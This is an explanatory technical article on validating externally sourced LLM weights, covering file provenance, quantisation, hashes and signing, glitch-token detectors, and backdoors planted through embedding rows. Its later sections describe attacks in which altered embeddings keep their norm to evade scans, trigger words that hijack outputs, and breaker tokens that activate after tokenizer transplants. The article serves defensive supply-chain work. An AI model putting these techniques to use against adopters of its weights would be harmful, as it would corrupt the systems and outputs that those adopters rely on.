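# Validating externally sourced model weights and responding to anomalous embeddings

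## What an organisation receives when it adopts outside model weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Many developers publish their weights, and other organisations (adopters) download them and run the model on their own machines. Validating these weights means checking that the files are the right ones and that the model behaves as the adopter expects. The adopter seldom trained the model and often got it from a third party.

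Part of the checking is examining embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments inside the model. Occasionally one is very different from the rest. This is usually an accident of training, but it could sometimes be the trace of an attack, so someone has to work out the cause.

### The files

Google's open-weight chat model *gemma-4-31B-it* is a fair example of a download in 2026. Its repository on Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site for models, is 62.6 GB.

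| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Two .safetensors files | 49.8 GB and 12.8 GB | The weights, including the embeddings |
| tokenizer.json | 32.2 MB | The vocabulary, and the rules for cutting text into pieces |
| chat_template.jinja | 18.7 kB | A script that lays out a conversation for the model |
| config.json | 4.62 kB | The model's dimensions and architecture |
| README.md | 28 kB | The model card, a description for human readers |

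The weights account for about 99.95 per cent of the bytes, but they are useless without the small files that make up the rest.

The tokenizer turns text into tokens and back. A token is a unit of text (a word, part of a word or a single byte) with a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. A model works properly only with the tokenizer it was trained with, and a mismatch can happen by accident. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) examined 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, and found that 26 lacked the field that names the rule for first splitting the text. For one small coding model, the software used a generic rule instead, which changed 6 to 8% of the prompt tokens. That model also scored very badly, but two larger models missing the same field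 worked, so Patodiya leaves the cause open.

The chat template turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads, with special control tokens marking where each speaker starts and stops. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that these formats differ even between models that began as the same base model. The template is a small program that runs on every conversation, so an adopter who inspects only the weight files has skipped some code. The template can also change independently of the weights. Google left the Gemma weights unchanged after release but altered the template about four months later to fix, among other things, its handling of missing values.

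Many adopters never see these files separately. GGUF, a format common on laptops and small servers, packs the weights and everything else needed to load the model into one file, according to the specification in Debian's *gguf.md*. The template is stored in the file's metadata, under a key that NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* identifies as "tokenizer.chat_template". Fixing the template therefore produces a new multi-gigabyte file, even though the weights are unchanged.

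### The route from developer to adopter

Several other parties may come between the developer and the adopter. A fine-tuner trains the published model further on a smaller set of examples, to specialise it or change its manner. A quantiser stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A reposter copies or repackages someone else's weights. A hosting site stores the weights, and its operators sometimes convert them themselves. Any of these parties can be the provider, meaning whoever supplied the weights the adopter runs.

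For example, the company Unsloth offers Google's Gemma 4 31B as *gemma-4-31B-it-GGUF*, in some twenty quantised versions from 8.5 GB to 35 GB. When Google repaired the model's template, these copies did not change until Unsloth applied the repair. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that keeps a version history of the repository, dates that update to 18 July 2026. Someone who downloaded the Unsloth file in June would therefore be running a different file from someone who downloaded it in August, though both would say they run Gemma 4 31B.

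Getting a copy of a model from someone other than its developer is normal. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download history, lists the repackager lmstudio-community among the site's top developers of all time. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that repackaged uploads are most common for small, popular models. It also notes that ModelScope distributes weights too, and that cloud services may keep their own cached copies.

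An adopter can find out only part of how a quantised file was made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, list the inputs to quantisation: the source weights, the recipe that assigns a number of bits to each part of the model, any calibration data, the tokenizer and other non-weight parts, and the build environment (the software environment that did the arithmetic). A change in any of them can change the output. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files, to see whether an outsider could rebuild a file exactly from what its publisher had recorded. This was not possible for any of the 198, because none recorded the build environment.

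The researchers found poor record-keeping but no sign that anyone had tampered with the files. Every repository was bound to fail the build-environment part of the test because GGUF has no field for that information. The source materials could still be obtained for 148 of the 198 repositories. In a trial on four repositories, the researchers supplied the missing settings themselves and reproduced seven of eight quantised files bit for bit.

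Fine-tuned models have a similar problem with lineage, the chain of parent models from which a model descends. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 95 software developers who reuse published models. Only 31.4% traced lineage beyond the immediate parent, and 45.3% named undocumented base models as an obstacle. To verify the base model, 40% relied on tags and model cards, while 14.7% audited it by hand or inspected its weights. The respondents came from more than 1,800 people invited, so they may well care more about the subject than most, and the true share who inspect the weights could be even lower. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of a model's components, data sources and lineage, is meant to supply the missing documentation.

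### Embeddings, the output matrix and tied embeddings

A model cannot do arithmetic on the word "cat". It does arithmetic on a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for the token, and this vector is the token's embedding. (The same word often refers to vectors that represent whole documents in a search database, which are a separate matter.) The embedding table holds one row per token. Here is a toy version, with five tokens and three dimensions:

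| Number | Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | cat | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | dog | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | sat | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | zq | 2.9 | −3.1 | 2.6 |

When "cat" occurs in the input, the tokenizer replaces it with the number 1, and the model fetches row 1 and passes (0.9, 0.3, −0.2) to its first layer. The rows for "cat" and "dog" are close together because training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The weight file contains only numbers. The tokenizer links row 1 to "cat", which is another reason to treat the tokenizer and weights as a unit.

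At the end of the model, a second matrix does the reverse job. This output matrix also has one row per token, and it turns the vector produced by the last layer into a score for each possible next token. Each score is the dot product of that vector and the token's row, calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose that after "the" the last layer produces (0.9, 0.8, −0.5), and that the output matrix contains the same numbers as the toy table. Then "cat" scores 0.81 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 1.15, "dog" 1.09, "sat" 0.04, "the" −0.10 and "zq" −1.17. A final step converts the scores into probabilities, which makes "cat" slightly more likely than "dog".

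Real embedding tables are much bigger. The configuration file of Qwen3-8B on Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a width of 4,096, so the embedding table holds about 622 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 1.24 GB. The output matrix is the same size, and together the two make up roughly 15% of the 16.4 GB that Qwen, the model's developer, publishes. Either matrix fits easily in an ordinary laptop's memory, so an adopter can examine every row.

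The toy example used one table as both the embedding table and the output matrix. Some real models do the same, and are said to have tied embeddings. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended the practice because it improved the models of the time. It also saves space, which matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, note that the embedding and output matrices hold over 73% of the weights in a model of 70 million parameters, but about 9% at 2.8 billion. Accordingly, Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more do not.

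In a tied model, the embedding and output share one matrix, so a strange row affects both how the model processes a token in its input and how readily it produces that token. An untied model has two matrices, and a row may be odd in one and ordinary in the other. Tying also affects what a normal row looks like. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a small research model, and found that the shared matrix was closer to the untied model's output matrix than to its embedding matrix (average similarity 0.72 against 0.53, where 1 means identical direction). The two versions had somewhat different training data, but the researchers saw the same pattern in other model families. A tied matrix and an untied embedding matrix therefore need different baselines for what is normal.

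### Backdoors, triggers and reference models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a firm uses a fine-tuned model to sort incoming invoices into "pay" and "query". The model does this well, except that it puts any invoice containing the trigger, the words "amber lantern", into "pay", whatever else is on it. The firm's acceptance tests will almost certainly not include those words, so the model will pass.

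The firm may also have the original model that the fine-tuner started from. If it has good reason to trust that original, it can use it as a reference model to compare with the suspect weights. The firm can give both models the same invoices, or subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ.

Differences from the reference weights prove little on their own, because fine-tuning changes weights and quantisation rounds nearly all of them. The comparison is also only as reliable as the reference. Government cyber-security agencies of eight countries make a similar point about test data in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, where they say that a comparison is invalid if somebody has compromised the data used for it.

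### Integrity, origin and behaviour

People who ask whether a downloaded model is "verified" may want to know whether the files are the ones the provider published, who made them, or how the model will behave. It is easy to mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another.

An adopter can check the integrity of the files with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so if the adopter's hash matches the one the provider posted, the download arrived intact. The hash will also match if the provider uploaded a backdoored model, because, as NCSC New Zealand notes, such checks verify integrity against the source and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

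A hash alone cannot establish where a file came from, because anyone who can replace the file on a web page can also replace the hash beside it. Model signing adds a cryptographic signature over the model's files, which ties them to the holder of a particular key. But the signature covers only the signer's own files, not the earlier files they were made from. Liu and Tsai observe that a quantiser's signature on a backdoored file is just as valid as one on a faithful conversion, and that the developer's signature on the original weights covers neither.

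A model file can be intact and correctly converted and still not work. Patodiya found examples in the Ollama library, in files that nobody had attacked. Seven of the 305 files solved at most six of 164 standard programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights, and the stored numbers in all five matched the rebuilt versions exactly, so these files were intact and had been made according to their conversion recipe. For one of the models, adding a calibration step to the recipe raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of compression. Likewise, a faithful conversion of backdoored weights keeps the backdoor, and the file will still match an exact rebuild.

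A failed check needs the same care, because a hash mismatch may result from tampering, a repaired chat template, or a quantiser using a newer version of the software.

In the toy table, the vector for "zq" is about five times as long as the next longest. This makes it an anomalous embedding, which is a row that is a statistical outlier, whatever the cause. "zq" may be an under-trained token, one that hardly ever occurred in the training text, so that training never moved its row into line with the others. A fine-tuner may have added it for an honest purpose, or somebody may have deliberately tampered with the row. The row's three numbers would be the same in each case, so telling the cases apart takes evidence from outside the row, such as the model's lineage, a reference model or the model's behaviour when the token is present. A model whose table has no outliers may still have a backdoor,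 because a backdoor can sit in any of the other weights.

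## Embeddings that are anomalous by accident, and the statistics that reveal them

Many anomalous rows belong to tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such under-trained tokens in all 24 open-weight models for which they published counts, so anyone scanning an embedding table should expect to find some. They are fairly easy to recognise because training affects the embeddings of unseen tokens in predictable ways.

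### How a token misses training

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, usually from less text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's gets a token whose embedding row receives almost no training.

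A single odd document can be enough to put a strange token in a tokenizer's vocabulary. StarCoder2's developers published the text they trained their tokenizer on, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strangest tokens. Several long ones came from one document that used mock Latin to illustrate the maximum length of Java variable names. "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect, came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game.

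BPE also produces tokens that are almost never used, because it keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. GPT-2's tokenizer learned the username "TheNitromeFan" in stages, one of which was "TheNitrome". Once the full name had its own token, "TheNitrome" was useful only where "Fan" did not follow, which was almost never. Developers leave some other entries untrained deliberately, such as slots reserved for later use, while others result from configuration errors. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 emoji tokens that their tokenizer cannot produce from any text.

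Reusing someone else's tokenizer makes the mismatch worse. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has more than 170. Similarly, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, a later model from other developers that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer.

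### What training does to an unseen token's rows

At each training step, the optimiser adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more probable. In an untied model, a row of the embedding table gets such an adjustment only when its token occurs in that step's text. Otherwise the only thing that can change it is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate η and a decay rate λ, an unseen token's row e changes like this:

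e ← (1 − ηλ) e

After T steps, the row has (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of its original length. For example, if η stays at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, the row shrinks to about 5% of that length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row keeps its random starting value, which is typically small, so the token ends up with a short row in both cases.

The output matrix behaves differently, because the model scores every token at every step and so every row changes. Let h be the vector from the last layer, w the token's output row, and p the probability that the model gives the token. In the simplest form of training, a token that is not the correct answer has its row updated as follows:

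w ← w − ηp h

An unseen token is never the correct answer, so every update pushes its row away from the current h. Over training, the row drifts away from the average h. All unseen tokens receive much the same updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this shared direction lets the model reliably assign very low scores to tokens that are never correct.

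### Land and Bartolo's two indicators

For untied models, Land and Bartolo measure the length, or norm, of each row in the embedding table:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

Here d is the number of dimensions. An unusually short row suggests an under-trained token. The row for "zq" in the toy table was unusually long, and a lack of training would not readily explain that in an untied model with weight decay.

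In a tied model the shared row also gets the output-side push at every step, so it does not simply shrink. For these models they use direction. They start from n tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as reserved entries or byte values that never occur in valid text, and average their output rows:

u = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and every row w of the matrix:

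C = 1 − (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose two reserved tokens have the rows (−0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.5, 0.2), so u is (−0.45, −0.45, 0.25). A token with the row (−0.9, −0.8, 0.6) has a distance of about 0.005 and is a strong suspect, even though its row is about twice as long as u. The toy table's "cat", with the row (0.9, 0.3, −0.2), has a distance of 1.89.

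Neither indicator works in every case. The norm depends on how the developer applied weight decay, which model documentation often leaves out. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affects only the weights in use at each step, so the rows of unseen tokens are short but not close to zero. The direction indicator requires hand-picked reference tokens. It can also flag a control token that marks the start of a text, because the model constantly receives that token as input but never has to predict it.

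OLMo 7B version 1.7 allowed an unusually direct check because its developers supplied a count of each token in the training data. Both indicators correlated strongly with these counts, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Land and Bartolo also tested the model's behavior with three prompts that make any normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all three.

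A test of 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as bad. Testing only the 993 with the most suspicious scores, the top 2%, found 175 of those 191, or 92%. The other 818 were false alarms by this test, so a suspicious score is a good reason to test a token but weak evidence on its own that the token is bad.

Across the 24 models, the confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The individual counts, now dated, include 20 of 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B, and 2,450 of 151,646 in Qwen1.5 32B. The Qwen figure is probably too low. Land and Bartolo confirmed 83% of the 2,966 Qwen tokens they tested, so there were very likely more below the cut-off.

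### What the tokens do in use

Under-trained tokens became widely known in 2023 through the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) recounts how Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a group of tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 that lay near the centre of the embedding space and that the models could not repeat correctly. Tokens that cause such odd behaviour are now called glitch tokens.

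A glitch token can make a model's answer irrelevant to the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible reply. When they deleted the space before the name, which turned "The Nitrome" into the single token "TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry dishes. Other failures are easier to miss. When asked to repeat the German word "wurden", Llama 2 13B returned "werden", a different form of the same verb. Replies to glitch tokens also averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens, so glitch tokens can raise running costs.

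Later models have the same problem. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes an exploration of those two models that consisted of asking them to repeat each string. The models sometimes mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing such tokens, cites user reports of similar trouble in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

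In their own experiments, they measured the effect on ordinary work by sampling 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and setting three tasks with each token: answering a question about a named thing, copying a string exactly, and completing an identifier in program code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. An adopter could run into this with a product name or a database field. For example, one model correctly described an icon library when given "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when given "fortawesome".

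An accidental glitch token can also be a security problem, so an anomalous embedding may be unsafe to leave alone even if nobody planted it. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, found that glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms, and reported their findings to nine model providers.

### Detectors that look beyond the row

Researchers have since built detectors that use more information than the length or direction of a row. Two useful measures for comparing them are precision, the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall, the share of all glitch tokens that the detector finds.

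Li and colleagues observed that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, and used this to build a detector called GlitchHunter. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the network into clusters. It then tests a 5% sample of each cluster by prompting the model, discards the clusters in which no sampled token fails, and repeats the process on the rest until it has no more clusters to discard. On eight models it reached an average precision of 99.44% and a recall of 63.20%, in about a fifth of the time needed to test the whole vocabulary.

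Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *GlitchProber* that glitch tokens produce unusual attention patterns (the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token) and unusual activations (the intermediate values inside its layers). In Llama 2, the differences were greatest in the later layers. Their detector prompts the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and records these internal values. It compresses them to 75 numbers per token and trains a simple classifier to separate the tokens that failed from those that passed. The classifier then screens the remaining 90%, and a flagged token is confirmed as a glitch token only if it also fails the repetition test.

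Zhang and colleagues report 100% precision, which the design guarantees because the final check is the same test that defines a glitch token. Recall is more informative, and it averaged 64.47% across five models. A run took an average of about an hour and a half on a workstation with two data-centre GPUs.

GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model uncertain. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction:

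H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. Entropy is close to zero when the model is sure of the answer and high when it spreads its bets. Calculating it for every token would be slow, so the search moves through the embedding space in small steps. From a current token c, it takes the 32 nearest neighbours and estimates the entropy of each from the slope at c:

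H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

Here e_t and e_c are the two tokens' embeddings. The search measures the actual entropy of the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, then continues from the one with the highest measured value. Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under each of their three prompts.

Wu and colleagues gave three methods the same budget of 2,000 tokens on each of ten models. On average, GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo's indicator found 886 and GlitchHunter found 83. The gap between the first two varied by model. In Llama 2 7B, GlitchMiner found 532 and the indicator found 186, but in Qwen2.5 7B the indicator found slightly more, 1,893 to GlitchMiner's 1,839. Wu and colleagues describe the indicator only as a search for small norms. If they also used norms for the two Gemma models, they may have underestimated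 it, because Gemma ties its embeddings and Land and Bartolo recommend using direction for tied models.

Ranking tokens by plain embedding norm thus finds about nine-tenths as many glitch tokens as GlitchMiner, without running the model. This makes it a natural first pass, followed by an entropy search for tokens whose rows look ordinary. GlitchHunter is harder to recommend because it performed poorly here, and Zhang and colleagues measured its recall at 26.52%, less than half of what its developers had reported.

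### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a glitch token, which differs from paper to paper. The four detection papers all examined a version of Llama 2 7B, with its vocabulary of 32,000. Land and Bartolo used the base model and the others the chat version, but that is unlikely to account for differences as large as these:

| Source | A token counts if the model... | Tokens |
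|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | gives it under 1% probability on all three prompts (639 tested) | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | fails to repeat it on all three prompts (2,000 tested) | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | about 2,300, from the reported recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | fails to repeat it on one prompt | 6,425 |

The looser tests also flag tokens that are not under-trained. Li and colleagues found that the glitch tokens they identified made up, on average, more than 2% of the text in three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Truly under-trained tokens would be far rarer, so the tokens they identified must include some that appeared often in training but that the models still handle badly.

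The same caution applies to the counts for 2026 models in Tang and colleagues' *GlitchPatch*. They tested every vocabulary entry, including the character fragments that Land and Bartolo leave out, and asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
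| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |

The test partly measures how capable a model is, so these percentages do not mean that under-trained tokens have become ten times as common since 2024. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet the smaller one fails on 12,000 more tokens, mostly in spelling and counting. The percentages would probably be far lower under Land and Bartolo's criterion, as they are for Llama 2.

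An adopter also cannot rely on a list of glitch tokens from another model. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and 13B had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common, even though they share a tokenizer. One test in garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, asks the model to repeat known glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", many of which come from GPT-2's vocabulary. A different tokenizer will usually split these strings into several ordinary tokens, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model with such a tokenizer has no glitch tokens in its own vocabulary.

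### Decomposing the output matrix

In May 2026 Miyashita proposed a different way to read the output matrix, which takes five lines of code and does not require running the model. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique that rewrites a matrix as a set of perpendicular directions in order of strength. If W is the output matrix and h the vector from the last layer, the scores for all tokens are

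W h = Σ sₖ (vₖ · h) uₖ

Each vₖ is a direction that h can take, and sₖ is how strongly the matrix responds to that direction. uₖ has one entry per token, which gives that token's share of the response. When h points along vₖ, the tokens with the largest entries in uₖ gain the most. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions in three models.

The lists formed recognisable groups. The strongest direction in GPT-OSS-120B favoured punctuation and common English words. The strongest in Gemma 2 2B favoured words spelt with the long s (ſ) of early printed books. Several strong directions in Qwen2.5 1.5B favoured Korean characters, and some of Qwen's groups contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

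Miyashita argues that these groups reflect text that is overrepresented in the training data, unlike glitch tokens, which come from underrepresented text. Training on frequent text repeatedly updates the rows of its tokens. When those tokens also occur in similar contexts, the updates are similar, and the rows develop a strong common component that appears among the leading directions. A token that never appears in training gets no such reinforcement, so it should not appear near the top of a list.

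That explanation is doubtful for the most striking groups. Land and Bartolo had found words with the same long s among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, whose vocabulary is the same size as Gemma 2's. They had also found Korean characters that never occur in normal text among the under-trained tokens of Qwen1.5. Unseen tokens end up with rows that point the same way, so a large enough group of them could produce a strong direction even if none of them is common in text. The decomposition shows how the output matrix would respond to a given h, but not whether the model ever produces that h, so a leading group might consist of tokens that the model has learned to avoid. Prompting the model with a few tokens from the group would help to determine whether they are under-trained.

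For glitch tokens, Miyashita proposes a separate score from the same decomposition, which adds up the size of a token's contribution to every direction:

WPS = Σ sₖ |uₖ|

Here uₖ is the token's entry for direction k. The norm of the token's output row is the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms, so the score is closely related to the norm. In GPT-OSS-120B, 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary, were flagged for low scores. They included reserved entries, Chinese lottery spam and one glitch token well known among Japanese users. Miyashita has not yet tested the score against a labelled set of glitch tokens, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

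Comparing base models with their chat versions may be more useful to an adopter. In Gemma 2 2B, chat training left the groups unchanged. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several groups of brackets and punctuation were replaced by words from Turkish, Korean and English. A provider's ordinary training can therefore rearrange the output matrix considerably without any tampering.

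## Attacks through the vocabulary and the embedding table

An attacker can put a backdoor in a single row of the embedding table. In Qwen3-8B, one row is about 8 kB of a 16.4 GB download. The altered row need not be a statistical outlier. Other attacks change the text that the rows stand for, without changing the weights.

### Backdoors in text classifiers

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) attacked BERT, an early language model that people fine-tune for tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They chose rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers, replaced their embeddings with vectors that the model would associate with the label they wanted, and also retrained the rest of the model. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a victim who downloaded it would.

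After this fine-tuning, a trigger made the model label every negative film review as positive. On ordinary reviews the model was 92.3% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a clean model, so the victim would not have noticed the attack. On spam, the trigger flipped only about 60% of messages.

The backdoor survives because fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a token that is absent from the new data. Fine-tuning more aggressively, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, cut the backdoor's success rate on reviews to between 50% and 63%, but it also lowered a clean model's accuracy by two percentage points. Under those conditions, replacing the embeddings without the retraining flipped only 30% to 39% of reviews. Much of the backdoor was therefore in other weights, which a scan of the embedding table would not cover.

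Kurita and colleagues recommend checking hashes and propose a behavioural test. The test inserts each vocabulary word into sample texts and plots the word's frequency against how often it flips the label. The triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates in the models for film reviews and offensive posts, but less clearly in the spam filter. The researchers expect more sophisticated triggers, such as combinations of words, to be harder to detect this way.

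A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that the retraining was unnecessary. They changed only one word vector in a BERT classifier. The trigger then worked on 100% of short film reviews, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 92.55%, because an input without the trigger never uses the altered row. When they used general text from Wikipedia instead of examples of the classifier's task, the trigger worked on 98.6% of long film reviews and 99.9% of Amazon product reviews. It still worked at least 98% of the time after a victim fine-tuned the model.

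They also kept the altered row at its original length, so a scan of row norms would miss it. In the toy table, changing the row for "sat" from (−0.3, 0.7, 0.5) to (0.7, −0.3, 0.5) gives a very different vector of the same length. A row-by-row comparison with a reference model would reveal the change immediately, as long as nobody had fine-tuned the model in between.

Yang and colleagues suggest that adopters without a reference model insert every rare word into a small set of test sentences and look for a word that makes the model give every sentence the same label. Testing 30,000 words in 50 sentences takes 1.5 million short classifications, which is manageable for a model as small as BERT.

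### From classifiers to generative models

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojFM*, applied the idea to four generative models, including Llama-3-70B and Mistral-8×22B. They changed only the embedding rows of the trigger words, which make up less than 0.001% of the weights. This took 2 to 8.5 hours per model on a single data-centre GPU. Their triggers were ordinary words, such as "literally" and "invariably", that do not look out of place in a sentence.

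This backdoor makes the model respond in much the same way to every input that contains the trigger, but the attacker cannot choose the response. When the researchers asked the models to classify film reviews and news articles, the models gave the same label to between 80% and 98% of the inputs with a trigger. A working model would split the reviews roughly evenly between two labels and the articles between four. The researchers also report that answers to open questions became similar, but this is harder to interpret because answers to questions from one collection are somewhat alike anyway.

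An adopter would probably assume the model was unreliable before suspecting an attack. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed, but the model would give a poor answer whenever a customer happened to write "literally".

The usual remedies did little to weaken the attack. The trigger originally made Llama-3-70B give 86% of film reviews the same label. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this to 85%, a filter that removes out-of-place words to 82%, and deleting the smallest fifth of the weights to 81%. Having the model rephrase each input first worked best, but only reduced the figure to 72%.

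As with classifiers, then, an attacker can backdoor a generative model by altering a few embedding rows, ordinary performance barely suffers, and clean fine-tuning does not remove the backdoor. But in this study at least, the attacker could not control a generative model's output as precisely. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so one vector can push it towards a chosen label, whereas a generative model can produce any text.

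The behavioural tests apply only partly to generative models. If the adopter uses the model to assign labels, they can still insert words and check whether the model keeps returning a single label. For free text, they would have to measure whether answers to unrelated questions become alike. Trying every token in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary in 50 prompts would take about 7.6 million responses, so it makes sense to start by comparing embedding rows with a reference model, which takes much less compute.

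A norm scan might catch this attack, because Nie and colleagues trained the altered rows without constraining their length. An outlier row for a common word is also more suspicious than one for a rare string, because lack of training cannot explain it. In a model with tied embeddings, the altered row would also change how likely the model is to output the trigger word, which could reveal the attack.

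### Breaker tokens

Developers sometimes add one model's vocabulary to another, for example in order to merge two models that have different tokenizers. In such a tokenizer transplant, the donor supplies the vocabulary and the base receives it. The base has no rows for the new tokens, so the software has to construct them. A common method first describes the donor's row x for a new token as a mixture of the rows d₁, d₂, … of tokens that both models share:

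x ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

It then applies the same proportions to the base's rows b₁, b₂, … for those shared tokens, which gives the new row y:

y = β₁b₁ + β₂b₂ + … + βₙbₙ

The same proportions can produce very different rows in the two models. In the toy table, "cat" minus "dog" is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which has a length of 0.17. If "cat" is (0.9, 0.1) and "dog" is (0.2, 0.9) in another model, the same subtraction gives (0.7, −0.8), which is about six times as long. Real software also rescales the rows, but a mismatch can remain.

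In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this mismatch to create "breaker tokens". A breaker token is a single extra vocabulary entry whose row has almost no effect in the donor. After a transplant, the row that the software builds makes the base output the token unprompted. The attacker changes nothing else in the donor and does not modify the base.

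The researchers tested 65 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model three sets of 256 prompts (general instructions, reading questions and arithmetic problems) and recorded the share of answers that contained the token. The figures below come from whichever prompt set gave the highest share.

| Models | Pairs | Share of the base's answers with the token | Share of the donor's answers with the token |
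|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 20 | At least 50% in 10 pairs | At most 5% in those 10 |
| Both of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 6 | 54% on average | 4.3% on average |
| Small base, large donor | 23 | 93% in the median pair | At most 1% in 12 pairs where the base's share was at least 90% |
| Large base, small donor | 16 | 65% on average | 7.8% on average |

The attack is powerful but unreliable. In two of the 20 small pairs, the token never appeared. Some of the successes also matter little in practice, because the transplant alone made the base model too poor to deploy. Moving Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary into Qwen3-0.6B without any attack raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 26 to 596.

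Liu and colleagues therefore selected pairs in which a clean transplant left the base model usable, raising perplexity by at most 25% and lowering accuracy by at most two points. In six of these pairs, the breaker token appeared in at least 90% of answers on one prompt set, so the attack does not depend on a faulty transplant.

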